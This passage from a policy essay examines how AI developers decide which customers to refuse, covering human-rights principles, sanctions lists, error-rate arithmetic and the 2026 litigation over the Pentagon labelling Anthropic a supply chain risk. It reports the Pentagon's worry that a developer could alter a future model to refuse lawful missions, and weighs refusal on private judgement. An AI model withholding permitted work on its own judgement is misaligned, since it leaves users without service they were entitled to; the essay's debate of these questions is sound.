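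On this view, the drug agreement does not change what the developer owes to the people in the laboratory's DNA database. Under Principle 19, a company linked to an abuse through a customer should use whatever influence it has to stop the abuse. If it has none and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that ending it might do. Under Principle 23, it should still obey the law, and look for ways to honour human rights when the two conflict. For the International Criminal Court, that could mean applying to the Treasury for a licence before closing the court's account.

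The principles are much less help with the logistics company, because they do not set a level of certainty for refusing a request. They rank harms by gravity, the number of people affected and whether the harm can be repaired. A developer that thinks there is a 9 percent chance that the watchlist is for tracking Uyghurs could cite the principles either for refusing to write the code or for asking more questions first. Ruggie wrote for every industry, including mines and clothing factories, where a company can send someone to look, but a developer may have only a few hundred lines of code and the customer's word.

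Private judgement can also be biased or secret, and it is hard to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI take opposite positions on Chinese-owned firms, and each position suits the company's business. Anthropic also used hidden code to identify certain users. WuXi could make the Pentagon defend its evidence before a judge, but a programmer who loses an account may never learn what the evidence was. Under Principle 29, companies should provide a complaints procedure for people they may have harmed, and under Principle 31 that procedure must be predictable and transparent. A developer that relies on the Guiding Principles to justify refusing customers should accept these duties too.

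### Lists as a minimum

One compromise is for the company to refuse everyone the law bars while remaining free to refuse others for its own reasons, as Anthropic does with its ownership rule. The company then stays within the law, and it doesn't have to take a customer back if the state removes that customer from a list for political reasons.

But refusing everyone flagged by either the official lists or the developer's own checks turns away more harmless applicants. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are harmful, and the lists name 2 of those and 20 harmless ones. The developer's checks catch 60 percent of harmful applicants and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. If the lists and the checks are independent, using both stops about 7 harmful applicants instead of 2, and turns away about 120 harmless ones instead of 20. The extra checks may well be worth using, since they turn away about 20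 harmless applicants for each additional harmful one they stop. But if the developer can only add names to the official lists, the 20 harmless applicants already on them stay shut out, however good its checks become at showing they are harmless.

This second objection applies fully only where the law forbids service, as it does for a judge on the SDN List. A developer that also treats the 1260H list as part of its minimum gives up a choice the law leaves to it. It makes more sense to count only binding prohibitions in the minimum and to treat everything else as evidence for or against serving a customer. A developer can also help people it has to refuse by applying for a licence, or by giving a listed customer a statement about the customer's clean record to use in a petition to OFAC.

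### The Pentagon and Anthropic

None of this covers the case where the customer is the government that writes the lists. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon knew about these terms when it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

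That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the Pentagon formalised on 3 March. This was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

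The Pentagon argues that a supplier cannot keep control over lawful military decisions. It also feared that Anthropic might alter a future version of Claude so it would not perform some missions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

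Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Once the Pentagon had installed the models on national security systems, Anthropic had no access to them, so it could not have switched them off during an operation.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

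| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No; the law concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract | Yes; Anthropic builds limits into Claude that could stop it doing what the Pentagon needs |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
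| Was the procedure fair? | No; Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes; Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| Result | Judge cancels the designation | Designation stands |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict, but the courts also read the same events differently. Judge Rita Lin, in California, thought the Pentagon had produced its reasons after the decision. The entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence office. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout the preceding two years, and that the Pentagon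 had kept giving it work until the negotiations failed (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed a designation when it could have stopped buying Claude, as Lin and Anthropic both agreed. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so it is hard to see how Anthropic held a veto over the military. The best answer is that contractors build Claude into products the Pentagon buys, so ending its own contract would not remove the model. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky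 subcontractors.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington held that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the risks. This argument for deference works better for Anthropic's restriction on surveillance than for its other restriction. How much surveillance Americans should live under is a political question, which elected officials have a much better claim to decide than a company's managers. The other restriction depends on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, and Anthropic probably knows more about that technical question than the Pentagon does. Even on surveillance, though, Anthropic had only refused to supply the tool and had not stopped the Pentagon from buying one elsewhere.

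The case also weakens the assumption that an official risk label reflects better information than others have. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. A hospital that found Anthropic on a list of supply chain risks would learn that the company had a dispute with the Pentagon, but very little about whether Claude was safe to use.

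For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California ruling still matters because it covers the president's order to other agencies and Hegseth's broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government admitted it had no legal basis for that ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements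 pointed to different threats. By 20 November the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

### A joint file, a reviewing body or limits on capabilities

Developers could share the judgement with each other by keeping a joint file of banned customers. Proposals so far are more limited. The American agencies that issued the September advisory want developers to exchange information about distillation, and Anthropic has asked the government how much of this exchange is allowed under antitrust law. The payment industry already has a joint file, a Mastercard database called MATCH, in which banks record merchants whose accounts they have closed for reasons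 such as fraud. An entry normally lasts five years. A similar file for AI developers would stop a distiller that one developer had caught from opening an account with another.

A shared file of refused customers would also spread mistakes if one developer's refusal bound the others. Suppose five developers each wrongly refuse 1 percent of harmless applicants, independently of one another. A harmless company that applies to all five has a one in 10 billion chance of being refused everywhere. If any one refusal binds the other four, the chance rises to about 5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵). Real mistakes overlap, so the true difference would be smaller, but a company wrongly entered in the file could lose access to every leading model at once. An agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer may also be an illegal boycott. The file would be safer if it recorded what a developer had observed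 and the other developers each decided for themselves whether to refuse.

An independent body could review refusals instead. Principle 30 of the Guiding Principles comes closest to proposing one, since it calls on joint industry initiatives to offer effective complaints procedures. The United Nations has had an ombudsperson for its al-Qaida sanctions list since 2009. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. This process offers wrongly listed people help that a one-way rule does not.

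A reviewing body for AI could not lift an American sanction, but it could tell a developer that a refusal went further than the law required. It would need to see confidential usage records, and it would rarely see classified evidence. If developers paid for it, critics would doubt its independence. It would also be slow. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, received over a million appeals in little more than a year and decided about 20 cases in 2021. A similar body could set precedents on police customers or sanctioned courts, but most people who lost an account would never get a hearing.

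The third option is to limit what a model will do and focus less on who is asking. The Next Web reports that critics of the Singapore sales want rules based on a model's capability rather than the customer's corporate address. Chris McGuire's own proposal only partly follows this approach, because he would use capability to decide which models to restrict and Chinese ownership to decide whom to keep out. Anthropic applies it more fully to Fable, whose safeguards block dangerous cyber requests from everyone. Such limits cover the extremist in Ohio, whom no foreign list could name, and they don't require tracing anyone's shareholders.

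Limits on dangerous capabilities, however, work only if the developer correctly identifies what is dangerous, and it may discover a model's abilities only after release. Security researchers also need some of the abilities that attackers want, so somebody has to decide which researchers to exempt, and this creates another list of trusted partners. The larger problem is that much serious abuse needs no dangerous capability. The user who wanted to track Uyghur travellers asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal, which any competent writing assistant can provide. Code that compares names on bookings with a watchlist is routine to write, so these limits would let the logistics company have it without anyone asking whose names were on the list.
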